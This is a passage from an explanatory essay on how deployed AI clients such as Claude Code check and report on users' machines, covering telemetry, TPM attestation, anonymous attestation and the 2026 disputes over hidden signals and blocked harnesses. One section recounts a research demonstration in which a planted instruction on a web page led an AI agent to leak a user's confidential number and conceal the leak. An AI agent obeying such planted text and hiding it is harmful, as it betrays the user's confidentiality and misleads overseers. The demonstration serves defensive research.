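# Software that checks and reports on users' machines in deployed AI systems: privacy, backlash and legitimacy

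## What the software checks and why developers want it

Companies that sell access to AI models often provide a program that customers install on their computers to send questions to the model and receive answers. The program may also check whether it is the genuine version, which server it contacts, and which time zone the computer is in, then report the results to the company. Such checks are much older than AI products, and disputes over them usually concern privacy and who controls the machine.

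Claude Code, a coding assistant from the US company Anthropic, is an example. When a programmer types a request, a program on their laptop, called the client, sends it with instructions and relevant files to a server that runs the model. Here the client is also a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, files and instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, the client places a short "attribution block" before the instructions, containing the client's version number and a fingerprint that it computes from the conversation. Anthropic's server normally removes the block before the model processes the text.

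A setting called the base URL determines where the client sends requests. By default, they all go to Anthropic. A user can instead send them to a gateway, a server run by an employer, a researcher or a reseller that forwards requests to the AI developer. In June 2026, two developers found that the client added a small hidden signal to its instructions when the base URL was a non-Anthropic address, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026).

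Users can switch off the openly documented block, but in versions before 2.1.229 this also removed it from requests in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews the assistant's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic says its server rejected some of these unidentified requests, and auto mode then failed on every action it sent for review. Later versions keep the block on auto mode requests that go straight to Anthropic, except with certain kinds of credential.

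### Identity, configuration and use

A client can report on the program, its settings, or what the user does with it. Public debate tends to conflate the three.

A check on the program's identity tests whether a request comes from the developer's own unmodified client. A version number alone is weak evidence, because any other program can send the same number. Developers who want more assurance use attestation, which is evidence, usually signed, that a machine or program is in a stated condition, for someone who cannot inspect it. (A signature here is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute.) Client attestation is attestation that the client is genuine.

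A configuration report covers how or where the client is set up, such as its server address (the base URL) or time zone. In leaked source code of Claude Code, the website Amplifying found 29 labels for the environment the client runs in, and code that recognises seven gateways. The software developer Schmalbach notes that people use the base URL for corporate gateways and third-party routers as well as for unofficial access, so an unusual address may belong to a cautious employer or to a reseller in breach of the terms.

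Reports on use describe activity. Most are telemetry, the usage and error data that a program sends to its maker in the ordinary course of running. In Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company describes logs of speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths, and gives users a way to turn them off. Full transcripts of a session go to Anthropic only if the user agrees to share them or files a feedback report. Other reports on use are less familiar:

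- On direct connections the client tells Anthropic by default which tools the assistant has just run and for how long. The example in Anthropic's guide is 742 milliseconds for a shell command and 9 for reading a file.
- Before the assistant fetches a web page, the client sends the site's hostname to Anthropic for comparison with a safety blocklist. Anthropic runs this check whichever cloud company supplies the model, though users can disable it.
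- An employer can collect its own record. Anthropic documents an export to the employer's systems that includes an event for each prompt a developer submits.

Checks on use are the most intrusive of the three. They record what someone asked, ran and visited, and that record grows with every session and may contain other people's confidential material. Checks on configuration come next, because a time zone and a server address can indicate where a person lives or works, and the user never typed either into a prompt. Checks on the software's identity tell the developer least about any individual, because they return the same result for every user of the same genuine version.

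That ranking needs some care, because someone who uses a hosted model has already handed over the prompt. This is why Anthropic says that the switch for the attribution block is there for compatibility and is not a privacy control. A check adds to the intrusion only through what it adds to the request. Disclosure also matters, because it lets users weigh a report and perhaps refuse it, a choice that even a tiny hidden report removes. Schmalbach contrasts ordinary telemetry, which has a name and some policy behind it, with the hidden signal, which had no visible setting or warning.

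### The roles in attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives a common vocabulary for attestation between machines. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334. The document is informational, not a formal standard, but engineers can apply its terms to very different products.

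The *attester* is the machine or program that produces the evidence. The *verifier* checks that evidence against expected values. The *relying party* uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to let a laptop onto an office network.

The procedure starts inside the attester, where one component measures another. For example, a computer's permanent start-up code might record which bootloader it is about to run, and the bootloader might then record the operating system. The attester turns these measurements into claims and normally signs them. Designers often use special hardware for this. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores records of the software a computer has started and signs them. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, or change without detection.

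The verifier then compares the claims with reference values, often from the manufacturer, using rules its owner has chosen. It also needs a reason to trust the signature, and usually relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the hardware. Its output may be a simple pass or fail, or a longer description. The relying party applies its own rules to this result and may grant full access, restrict it or refuse it.

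Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for evidence to reach the verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and presents that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The choice affects privacy because the relying party may also see the evidence itself in the background-check model.

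An AI developer that checks its own client can write the program, choose the expected values, appraise the evidence and decide what happens to the request without involving anyone outside the company.

Attestation can cover more than a program's identity. Under the definition Birkholz and colleagues adopt, evidence may include configuration data, telemetry and inferences. A program's identity can also reveal how a device is used. In their example, evidence that a device runs a blood pressure monitoring application may reveal something about its user.

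### Who has to prove something to whom

Much the same technique lets a company demand evidence from a customer's machine or a customer demand it from a company's server. In each case, power shifts toward the side that demands the evidence.

*GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the first sort. It is meant to let a model provider run its model on a customer's phone or home router without letting the customer see inside the model. The device obtains a software image that a trusted third party has checked, and starts it in a protected area of an Arm processor. It then sends the provider evidence that the area is set up correctly. The provider sends the model only after receiving this evidence. The paper explicitly assumes that the provider does not trust the client, and it treats the device's ordinary software, including its user's apps, as malicious.

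Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, describes the reverse arrangement in *Remote Attestation*, where the customer's software checks the server. Before a customer sends any data, a proxy program on the customer's side requires evidence that the server's processor and graphics chip are genuine, that debugging access is closed, and that the expected code is running. On servers with AMD processors, the proxy checks the processor evidence itself and uses an NVIDIA service for the graphics chip. On servers with Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token. If the evidence does not match, the proxy refuses the connection. The proxy encrypts each request with a key tied to the evidence, so the server's operator cannot read the request in transit.

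| | An AI developer checks its own client | Siby and colleagues | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | User's computer | User's phone or other device | Company's server |
| Party relying on the result | AI developer | Model provider | Customer |
| What the relying party can withhold | Service | The model | The customer's data |
| Party kept from looking inside | Depends on the design | Owner of the device | Operator of the server |

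The party that sets the conditions gains leverage over the party that must meet them. Under the scheme of Siby and colleagues, phone owners give up the ability to inspect part of a device they bought, while under Cohere's scheme the server's operator gives up access. Cohere's customers still have to trust the chip makers and the code inside the protected area, which Cohere says is open to inspection and reproducible from source. Cohere's account of its own product is better evidence of what the design is meant to do than of how well the product works.

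Attestation can run in both directions. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attester may request the verifier's own evidence before sending anything sensitive. A developer who demands proof from users could therefore offer them proof in return.

### The reasons developers and governments give

**Resale and distillation.** Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when competitors do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says that resellers supplied the access, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.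 When traffic is mixed like this, a sign of an altered client or a known reseller's address could be a useful clue. According to the technology news site Noqta (2026), Anthropic described the hidden signal as an experiment against account abuse and distillation. Resellers also have more ordinary customers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations" that buy access abroad and pass it on to startups and professionals inside China.

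**Support and rate limits.** A company can trace a fault more easily if it knows which version sent a request, and it can apply the right usage limits if it recognises its own client. Anthropic mostly implies this reason in its documentation. It says that it reads the attribution block "for attribution", and warns that gateways which remove headers can break particular features. Its servers also return figures that let the client show subscribers how much of their plan they have used.

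When a customer runs a model on its own hardware, the developer can no longer be sure that safety filters and logging are in place. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, proposes using trusted execution environments to show that every request passes through the required filters, access controls and logs. An auditor could check the process without needing to collect users' chats. Gloria Z, who wrote the piece during a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, counts the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst possible failures. The proposal is mainly about data centres but would also apply to any machine the developer does not control.

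**Protecting model weights on the device.** A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Siby and colleagues cite an earlier study of roughly 40,000 Android apps, which found that 41% had no protection for their models and that simple attacks defeated some of the protection the others used. Their own remedy was a prototype, which they tested in a simulator because processors with the necessary features were not yet on sale. They reported an overhead of 1.7 times the instructions that an ordinary virtual machine needed.

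**Enforcing export rules.** US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and some proposals would require chips to report their location. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines these controls by giving foreign laboratories another way to catch up. It also bans commercial access to Claude in China, and by Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, on national security grounds. A time zone or a proxy address could help it find customers who evade the ban.

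The US government has taken up part of this case. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that a day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill that would require assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions. Those measures target the organisations that extract the models. A company that wants to check its customers' computers also needs to argue that the threat makes that particular check necessary.

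### Justified, lawful, accepted

Whether a check is justified depends on how serious the problem is, how much the check reduces it, and whether something less intrusive would work as well. It also depends on how often the check flags legitimate users or machines as violators (false positives). An engineer whose employer routes all traffic through a gateway may look much like a reseller's customer from the server's side. Inspecting the client's code can show what the client sends, but not how many resellers the company caught or how many engineers it wrongly flagged.

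Whether a check is lawful is a separate question from whether it is useful, and depends on what the company told users, what it collected from their machines, and which country's rules apply.

Acceptance of a check, which can be partly observed, is what the people subject to it say and do about it, such as complaining, cancelling, looking for a way around it, or carrying on. Legitimacy is whether they have good reason to accept it, whatever they do. Birkholz and colleagues draw a similar distinction for machines between trust, which is a choice, and trustworthiness, which is a quality of the machine. Users who have never heard of a hidden signal will not protest against it, so their silence is not evidence that they would have agreed to it. Users may also reject a modest, well-explained check because a company previously abused a similar one.

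## What attestation can prove and what it reveals: the theory

Hardware attestation, which uses a chip such as the TPM, gives a company the best evidence it can get about the software on a remote computer. This evidence is hard to forge. It can also reveal more than the company needs to know, and the company can use it to turn away customers who have changed the software on their own machines.

### How the chip builds its record

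A TPM keeps its records in a small set of registers. According to Arthur and Challener's *Platform Configuration Registers*, these records cover both programs and the configuration data they use. The records rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing one character of the file changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to a file that produces it. Many TPMs use SHA-256, whose digests are 256 bits long.

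The procedure runs as follows:

1. When the computer starts, the register holds a known value, usually zero.
2. Before a program starts, the software already running hashes it and passes the digest to the TPM.
3. The TPM joins the digest to the register's old value, hashes the two together and stores the result: new = H(old || digest), where H is the hash function and || means "joined to". Engineers call this step extending the register.
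4. The verifier sends a random number, or nonce, that it has not used before.
5. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the register values, using a private key that stays inside the chip. The signed result is a quote.
6. The computer sends the quote to the verifier, along with a log of everything it measured. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares the entries with the software it expects.

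Software can extend a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so nobody can remove a measurement once the TPM has added it. According to *TPM2 Quote*, a tutorial on the signing command, the quote contains a signed hash of the register values, not the values themselves, and the verifier replays the log to check whether it produces the same hash. A false or missing entry would produce a different hash, so the log needs no signature of its own.

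The nonce stops an attacker from saving a quote made while the machine was in good order and sending it again after changing the software, as GyroidOS's *Measured Boot and Attestation* explains. The nonce is a number the verifier has only just chosen, so a quote that contains it must be new.

### An example with two programs

Suppose a computer starts program A, and A then starts program B. The register begins at 0, becomes r₁ = H(0 || digest of A), and ends at r₂ = H(r₁ || digest of B). Since r₂ depends on r₁, a change to either program changes the final value.

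This example replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The new value is the remainder when (10 × old + digest)² is divided by 97. The digest of A is 5 and the digest of B is 8.

| What the computer runs | Register after the first program | Register after the second program |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5² = 25, remainder **25** | 258² = 66,564, remainder **22** |
| A changed (digest 6), then B | 6² = 36, remainder **36** | 368² = 135,424, remainder **12** |
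| A, then B changed (digest 9) | 5² = 25, remainder **25** | 259² = 67,081, remainder **54** |
| B, then A | 8² = 64, remainder **64** | 645² = 416,025, remainder **89** |

A verifier that expects 22 will notice all three departures, including the one where both programs are genuine but run in the wrong order.

The second row also shows why each program must be measured before it runs. The changed version of A is now in control and can give the TPM any digest it likes for B. But the register already holds 36, so an attacker needs a false digest that changes 36 to 22. Under the toy rule, the attacker could find that digest, 61, by trying all 97 possibilities. With SHA-256 there are more than 10⁷⁷ possible digests, and nobody knows a practical shortcut.

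In the start-up sequence that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the chain of measurements starts with permanent code that nothing measures, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about that code. The TPM records what other components send it and inspects nothing itself, so the evidence is sound only if the first of those components is trustworthy.

### Why a secret in ordinary software proves less

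A developer could hide a secret key inside the client instead of using the chip. The client would sign each request with the key, and the developer's server would check the signature. The cryptography would be as strong as the TPM's, but the key would have to be in the computer's memory whenever the client used it. The owner of a laptop controls its operating system, which can read the memory of any ordinary program. So the owner can copy the key into a different program, or alter the client so that it signs whatever they like. In both cases the signature is valid, so checking it doesn't prove that the request came from the developer's unmodified client.

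Developers can make the key harder to extract by scrambling the code or replacing the key with each release. But once one person extracts a key, they can publish it for anyone to use. A software secret therefore shows only that someone had a copy of the genuine client. This may be enough to stop casual imitation, and it can tell a developer which program honest customers are using, but it is weak protection against a reseller with a financial reason to spend a week extracting the key. Any client attestation for a tool like Claude Code has this weakness if it runs entirely in software on the customer's laptop.

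Birkholz and colleagues rank the available protections from weakest to strongest. The weakest is the separation that an ordinary operating system keeps between programs, which depends on restricting administrator access. Trusted execution environments, which only security software can enter, are stronger. The strongest is specialised hardware that resists someone who opens the chip or disturbs its power supply. They write that in many cases the device's user or owner must not be able to change or extract the keys. Operating-system separation cannot meet that requirement on a personal computer, because the owner is also the administrator.

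The middle of the scale is still hard to reach on consumer devices. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues note that Intel has withdrawn its SGX protected areas from end-user devices, and that the older protected area on Arm phones has suffered serious attacks. They used the same newer Arm design as Siby and colleagues, and found that running eight models in its protected area took at most 22% more processor instructions than running them in an ordinary virtual machine. These tests, too, ran in a simulator, and the team calls the figures preliminary. They also excluded physical attacks, although the adversary they describe is a customer who has the device.

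Hardware makes cheating harder but not impossible. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI models and found that fifteen already had some commercial technology to support them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and Ansari lists subverting attestation as something a dishonest operator might do. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

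### What a perfect proof leaves out

Even if nobody can extract the key and every measurement is correct, attestation shows only which software the computer started. It doesn't show whether that software is any good, since a program with a serious flaw also has a valid digest.

A TPM quote also doesn't show what has happened since the measurements were taken. A nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements inside may date from when the computer started, possibly weeks earlier. An attacker who takes over a running program can leave its recorded digest unchanged. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence, and say that designers can only limit how old the evidence is when someone relies on it.

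The verifier must also confirm that it is connected to the machine it checked. A compromised computer could pass the verifier's nonce to an uncompromised one and return that computer's quote as its own. Designers can prevent this by tying the evidence to the encrypted connection, so that the program at the other end must be the one the evidence describes.

Attestation cannot establish a user's purpose. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) discuss security hardware that sits beside an AI chip and can see all data going in and out. They write that even this hardware cannot observe malicious intent, which is not a technical property, or establish who really benefits from a computation. It can also get only limited information about where its inputs come from and what happens to its outputs. For example, they write, a developer could avoid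 a limit on model size by training several smaller models separately and combining them later.

The same gap matters for distillation. A laboratory could install the genuine client on real laptops, have a script type the questions, and save the answers from the screen. Its attestation quotes would be valid and identical to those from a programmer using the same client to fix a bug. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to look at what they ask and how often, which its own servers already record. Attestation could still help by forcing the laboratory to use real machines and the genuine client, which costs more than sending requests directly. The developer would need to show that the extra cost is large enough to matter.

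### Linking one machine's reports together

Each TPM has its own permanent key, which the manufacturer can certify as belonging to a genuine chip. If the TPM signed every quote with that key, anyone who received a quote could recognise the machine the next time it sent one. Two companies that compared their records could tell they had served the same computer.

The early solution was a privacy certificate authority, an intermediary that knows the TPM's permanent key so that no one else needs to. The TPM creates a fresh signing key and proves to the authority that it is a genuine chip. The authority certifies the fresh key, and the verifier sees only that certificate. The authority has to be online for every transaction, yet it needs to be as secure as an ordinary certification authority, which normally works offline. If it shares its records with a verifier, or they leak to one, the verifier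 can identify the TPM.

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, removed the intermediary from the individual transaction. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specifications, adopted their scheme. It works like this:

- The TPM holds a secret number, f. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks once that the chip is genuine and gives it a certificate for f without learning what f is.
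- To produce evidence, the TPM and the computer around it prove that they hold a valid certificate for some secret number. They do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The verifier sees neither f nor the certificate.
- The TPM also sends a pseudonym, N = ζᶠ mod Γ. Here Γ is a large prime number, "mod Γ" means the remainder after dividing by Γ, and ζ is a base that the two sides agree on.

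The choice of base determines how much verifiers can link. If the TPM uses a new random base each time, its pseudonyms look unrelated. If it derives the base from the verifier's name, each verifier sees the same pseudonym on every visit, but different verifiers see different ones. With toy numbers, let f be 6 and Γ be 23. A shop whose name gives the base 2 always sees 2⁶ mod 23 = 18, while a bank whose name gives the base 3 always sees 3⁶ mod 23 = 16. With numbers of realistic size, the shop and the bank cannot work out that their pseudonyms belong to the same machine.

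Brickell and colleagues proved the scheme secure, assuming that two well-studied mathematical problems are hard and treating the hash function as perfectly random. Unlike some related schemes, it doesn't let anyone remove the anonymity later.

Total anonymity would also protect cheats, so the scheme lets verifiers reject chips whose secrets have leaked. A verifier that knows a leaked secret f calculates ζᶠ and refuses any machine whose pseudonym matches. In 2006 John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, asked on a cryptography mailing list what would happen to those on such a blacklist. Finney (2006), in *Unforgeable Blinded Credentials*, replied that the system would presumably shut out the listed keys. The cryptography doesn't determine who may add a key to the list, or how the owner of a wrongly listed machine could appeal.

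The check also fails if the thief keeps f private. A verifier can then look for one pseudonym that appears suspiciously often, but only if the machine uses the same base for a while. The longer it keeps the same base, the more of its ordinary activity the verifier can link. An AI developer looking for one laptop that serves a thousand accounts would therefore want a longer period than a customer who values privacy.

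Later researchers found weaknesses in the scheme and in the models used to judge such schemes. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, showed that the scheme leaves too much work to the TPM's host computer, and that corrupt administrators could exploit this to violate users' privacy. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, reported that an insecure protocol could count as secure under the models then in use. They found this especially disturbing because DAA, unlike most protocols of its complexity, was already in products.

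A more basic limit for AI services is that anonymous attestation would not make a paying customer anonymous, because the customer logs in to an account that is usually linked to an email address and a bank card. Attestation of this kind would stop the developer from adding a permanent hardware identifier to the account's records, and from linking a work account and a personal account through a shared laptop.

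### Revealing the whole software list

The log that accompanies a quote can identify a machine even when the signature doesn't. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces the log from one Ubuntu computer, which lists 136 measured events from start-up alone. A log that also covered applications would be longer and more personal.

*Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026), a draft described as work in progress, argues that earlier work considered only in passing that the party asking for evidence might be malicious and might use attestation to extract information that the machine would not otherwise give up. Serial numbers and permanent keys identify a machine directly, and a list of installed software or connected devices can identify it indirectly because few machines share the same combination. An attacker can also use that list to choose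 which known security holes to try.

In 2004 Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation as a remedy. A bank, for example, cares whether a customer's machine has some property, such as being free of known security holes, rather than which version of each program it runs. In their approach, a trusted party examines configurations and certifies those that have the property. The machine then proves that it is running one of the certified configurations, and later versions of the idea let it do so without revealing which one.

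Ounsworth and colleagues describe similar proofs in current terms. A machine could show that its firmware is at least as recent as a required version without revealing the version number, or that a component belongs to an approved set without revealing which one it is. When a simple answer is enough, they recommend that the verifier report only "baseline satisfied" to the relying party, without the list of components. They also want the machine to keep a list of trusted verifiers and the kinds of information each may request, and to encrypt sensitive evidence so that only those verifiers can read it.

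Each of these methods leaves someone with considerable power or knowledge. Under property-based attestation, the certifier decides which software is acceptable and must withdraw certificates when it discovers new faults. A small software maker may wait a long time for its first certificate. Some properties, such as "has the latest security update", are easy to test, but others, such as "will not help a competitor train a model", are hard even to define. Ounsworth and colleagues concede that a verifier often needs detailed evidence, so their framework can limit and document that disclosure but usually cannot eliminate it.

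Much of their protection depends on the verifier and the relying party being separate organisations. When an AI developer checks its own client, it fills both roles, so shortening the answer protects nobody. To get the protection, the developer would have to have an independent body do the verifying, or accept a proof computed on the customer's machine that reveals only whether the property holds.

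### Locking out rival or modified software

Attestation also allows a service to refuse customers whose software works but comes from another supplier. Ounsworth and colleagues use the term "vendor info" for evidence that identifies a device's maker or model. They warn that services could use it to lock customers in to one supplier, force them to replace old devices, or exclude products that follow all relevant standards. They consider restrictions based on vendor info appropriate inside a company network or data centre. On the open internet, they say, a device should not disclose this information unless its owner has explicitly agreed to join a service that needs it.

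Seth Schoen of the EFF had proposed a more drastic remedy in 2003, which he called owner override. A computer's owner, while sitting at the machine, could instruct the TPM to issue evidence describing it however they wished, even falsely. Malicious software could not give this instruction, so the owner would still learn about any tampering by an attacker. An employer that owned its staff's laptops could still check them, because it would control the override. But a website could no longer insist on a particular browser, since an owner using a different one could have the computer report the approved browser.

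Critics replied that an owner override defeats the purpose of attestation, because a remote company learns nothing from evidence that any owner can forge undetectably. They are right whenever the owner is the person under suspicion. Birkholz and colleagues name mobile phones and login security keys as common cases in which the user must be unable to forge evidence. An override would make attestation worthless to a bank that relies on those devices to confirm who is logging in.

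Schoen's proposal is useful because it separates two purposes that the technology combines. The first is to protect owners, and organisations acting for them, against attackers, and the second is to let a company check up on the owners themselves. An override serves only the first purpose. An AI developer that uses attestation to catch resellers wants the second, so it could not accept an override. It would have to persuade customers that its reasons justify making their machines produce evidence that can be used against them.

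A narrower compromise would let the machine's owner refuse to send evidence but not falsify it, so the company could still rely on any evidence it received. The owner would have a real choice if the company responded to a refusal by asking for another form of identification, but little choice if it closed the account and its competitors had the same rule.

### Hidden reporting and declared disclosure

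None of the designs so far shows users what a program has sent about them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on an AI provider's servers. It considers services that run a model in a trusted execution environment so that the provider cannot read its customers' prompts. An AI agent in such an environment still has to send data out, for instance to search the web, and the provider may want some information for safety monitoring or repairs.

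Their rule is "confine or declare". Information derived from a user's data stays inside the protected area unless the system first records exactly what it will send, to whom, and for what stated reason. The user can read these records later. The system doesn't ask permission, because agents often work while their users are offline.

The prototype, called CORDE, consists of two services in separate protected areas. One runs the model and the agent, and the other keeps the log. When the agent tries to send data out, the first service submits a declaration to the second and releases the data only after the second confirms that it has stored the declaration.

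Before sending any data, the user's software uses attestation to check that both services run the expected code. It also checks that the agent writes to the log the user will later read, since a dishonest provider could otherwise record declarations in one log and show users another. The log numbers each user's records consecutively and signs the latest number, so a missing record leaves a visible gap.

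Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an attack. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to anyone, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a planted instruction telling the agent to put the number into a web address, open it, and not mention having done so. The agent obeyed and replied that the café was open from 7 to 7. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the declaration showed the number in the outgoing address. A second agent inside the protected area then traced the leak to the planted instruction and reported this to the provider without revealing the number.

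The software in that demonstration was genuine throughout. Attestation would have confirmed as much while the agent was giving the secret away.

The team also measured how much declarations slowed the agent on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of test tasks in which an agent uses imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. An average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. The agent completed only 13.28% of the tasks, but it had the same success rate and made the same requests with and without declarations, so its failures don't affect the comparison. All 13,402 requests that the outside services received matched a declaration exactly.

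In a separate test, a log running on three machines handled about 880 declarations a second, which the team estimates would be enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once. When they made the log fail on purpose, the system sent nothing out.

These results come from the system's own designers, who say that their tests fall short of a formal proof. The design also requires users to trust the chip makers, and to either read the code or rely on someone who has. If the log becomes unavailable, users see an error but cannot tell whether the cause was an accident or a cover-up. CORDE cannot control what recipients do with the data afterwards. Somebody also has to read the declarations, which would soon become tedious at about 18 per task.

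A provider could also declare a message that only it understands. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid this because the record could be examined later. The hidden signal in Claude Code is a reason to doubt that assumption. A declaration of the exact contents would have included that signal without explaining it. To apply the principle to a program on the user's own machine, a developer would have to declare what each field means as well as what it contains. The timing results suggest that the slowdown would be small.

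### The general case against, and the defence

Some critics reject the whole approach. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, made this case in an FAQ on trusted computing, the industry's name for TPMs and the software built around them. He began the FAQ in 2002, when Microsoft was planning a secure version of Windows called Palladium. Anderson argued that whoever controls such a system gains enormous power over everyone who depends on it. A software company could encrypt customers' documents so that only its own program could open them, which would make it expensive to switch to a rival. A court or government could order a document deleted from every machine that held a copy. He also pointed out that security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security, whether or not it deserves trust.

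Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing" in the same year. He thought its purpose was to make computers systematically disobey their owners. He stressed that users would lose the ability to change their software, because a modified program would no longer pass the checks. He objected even if the company behind the checks behaved well, because users could not resist if it started behaving badly.

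Defenders answered that critics were blaming the chip for what others might do with it. David Safford of IBM, which was then putting such chips in its laptops, replied in 2002 that the chip doesn't control which programs may run and that owners can switch it off. He added that it is poorly suited to copy protection because it wasn't built to withstand physical attack by its owner. He said its main uses were protecting the owner's keys and detecting intruders. Birkholz and colleagues also give examples of protective uses, such as a hospital system that refuses to send medical records to a computer in an unknown state.

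Both sides describe the technology accurately but disagree about who will set the conditions. A TPM does what Safford said if the computer's owner chooses the expected values, and what Anderson feared if a few dominant companies choose them and refuse service to computers that don't match. Safford's point that owners can switch the chip off is persuasive only while they can do so without losing services they need. Anderson's and Stallman's warnings concern what companies could do, and are not by themselves evidence that any particular company will do it.

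Petrie and colleagues face the same dispute in their 2025 proposal to enclose AI chips in tamper-proof cases with a second processor that can verify, and if required enforce, rules about how the chips operate. One use is to check how chips are configured. The owner of a small group of chips could prove that the chips have only a slow connection to the outside world and so are not part of a larger system. The owner might then be exempt from more detailed checks. A data centre operator could prove that all the chips it bought are on site and connected together. Other uses include counting the computation used to train a model and estimating a chip's location from signal delay.

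The original idea, from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, was meant to avoid the critics' objections. The devices would apply an agreed set of rules by themselves and never report to anyone. Authorities would not know who owned the devices. The rules would forbid any later update that added a reporting requirement.

Petrie, Dalrymple and their co-authors concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A device can't judge intent, and many safety properties are too vague for it to test, so some information has to reach a human authority. Nobody could justifiably trust a new device to be free of faults, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of owners and locations. The designers also couldn't yet define "reporting back" precisely enough for a device to recognise and block an update that introduced it. Even if that became possible, Petrie,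 Dalrymple and their co-authors saw little guarantee that the people in charge of the rules would agree to limit their own power in this way.

They acknowledge that whoever sets the rules could easily exert great power over the devices. For instance, a rule that chips need a regularly renewed licence would act as a remote off switch. They suggest safeguards including publishing the whole design for inspection, requiring several governments to approve changes, and guaranteeing that some kinds of computation will always be available, which they compare to a bill of rights. To stay closest to the original idea, they favour devices that only verify claims and accept no forced updates.

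Their proposal is for the most powerful AI chips, and most of the risks they describe involve states. They think restricting small-scale computing is largely futile because determined offenders could always find unrestricted hardware. Their argument therefore gives little support to similar checks on an individual customer's laptop.

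## What inspection of Claude Code showed in 2026

Three disputes over Claude Code show what an AI developer's checks look like on an ordinary customer's laptop. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked other programs that presented themselves as Claude Code. In March it accidentally published the client's source code, and readers found a client attestation check in it. In June developers took the finished program apart and found a hidden marker that described where its requests were going. None of these checks used a TPM or any other security hardware.

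### The block on outside harnesses

Subscribers to Claude pay a fixed monthly price, while developers who connect their own software normally pay by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. For heavy users the subscription can be much cheaper. Some outside harnesses identify themselves to Anthropic's server as Claude Code so that people can use them with a subscription.

Anthropic blocked these harnesses in January 2026. It also banned some users by mistake, and in May it partly reversed the block.

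The developer alex000kim wrote on 31 March that Anthropic had sent legal threats to OpenCode, an open-source harness, ten days earlier. OpenCode then removed its built-in Claude login, and its users turned to unofficial plug-ins. In alex000kim's account, the dispute was about money, because outside tools were accessing Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, at subscription prices.

By the spring, the server tested whether a client was genuine partly by checking the opening words of the instructions that the client sends for the model. minzique reports in *How Claude Code actually works* that when someone logs in with a subscription, the server rejects the request unless those words identify the program as Claude Code or as something built with Anthropic's toolkit for agents. minzique found this by extracting and reading about 3,000 modules from each release, and by recording live traffic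 where the code left questions open. Each request also carries a label showing how the user started the client, for example from a terminal, a code editor or a script.

All of this is self-reported and is no stronger as evidence than a version number. If another program copies the wording, the server can rely only on indirect signs, such as unusual patterns of use, which honest subscribers may also show. This may be how the mistaken bans happened.

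The block protected Anthropic's prices more than its models. A programmer who pays for a subscription but prefers a different harness is not reselling Claude or using it to train a competitor. Anthropic has a fair interest in deciding what its subscription covers, but that interest justifies less intrusion than preventing large-scale copying of a model would.

### The attestation code in the leaked source

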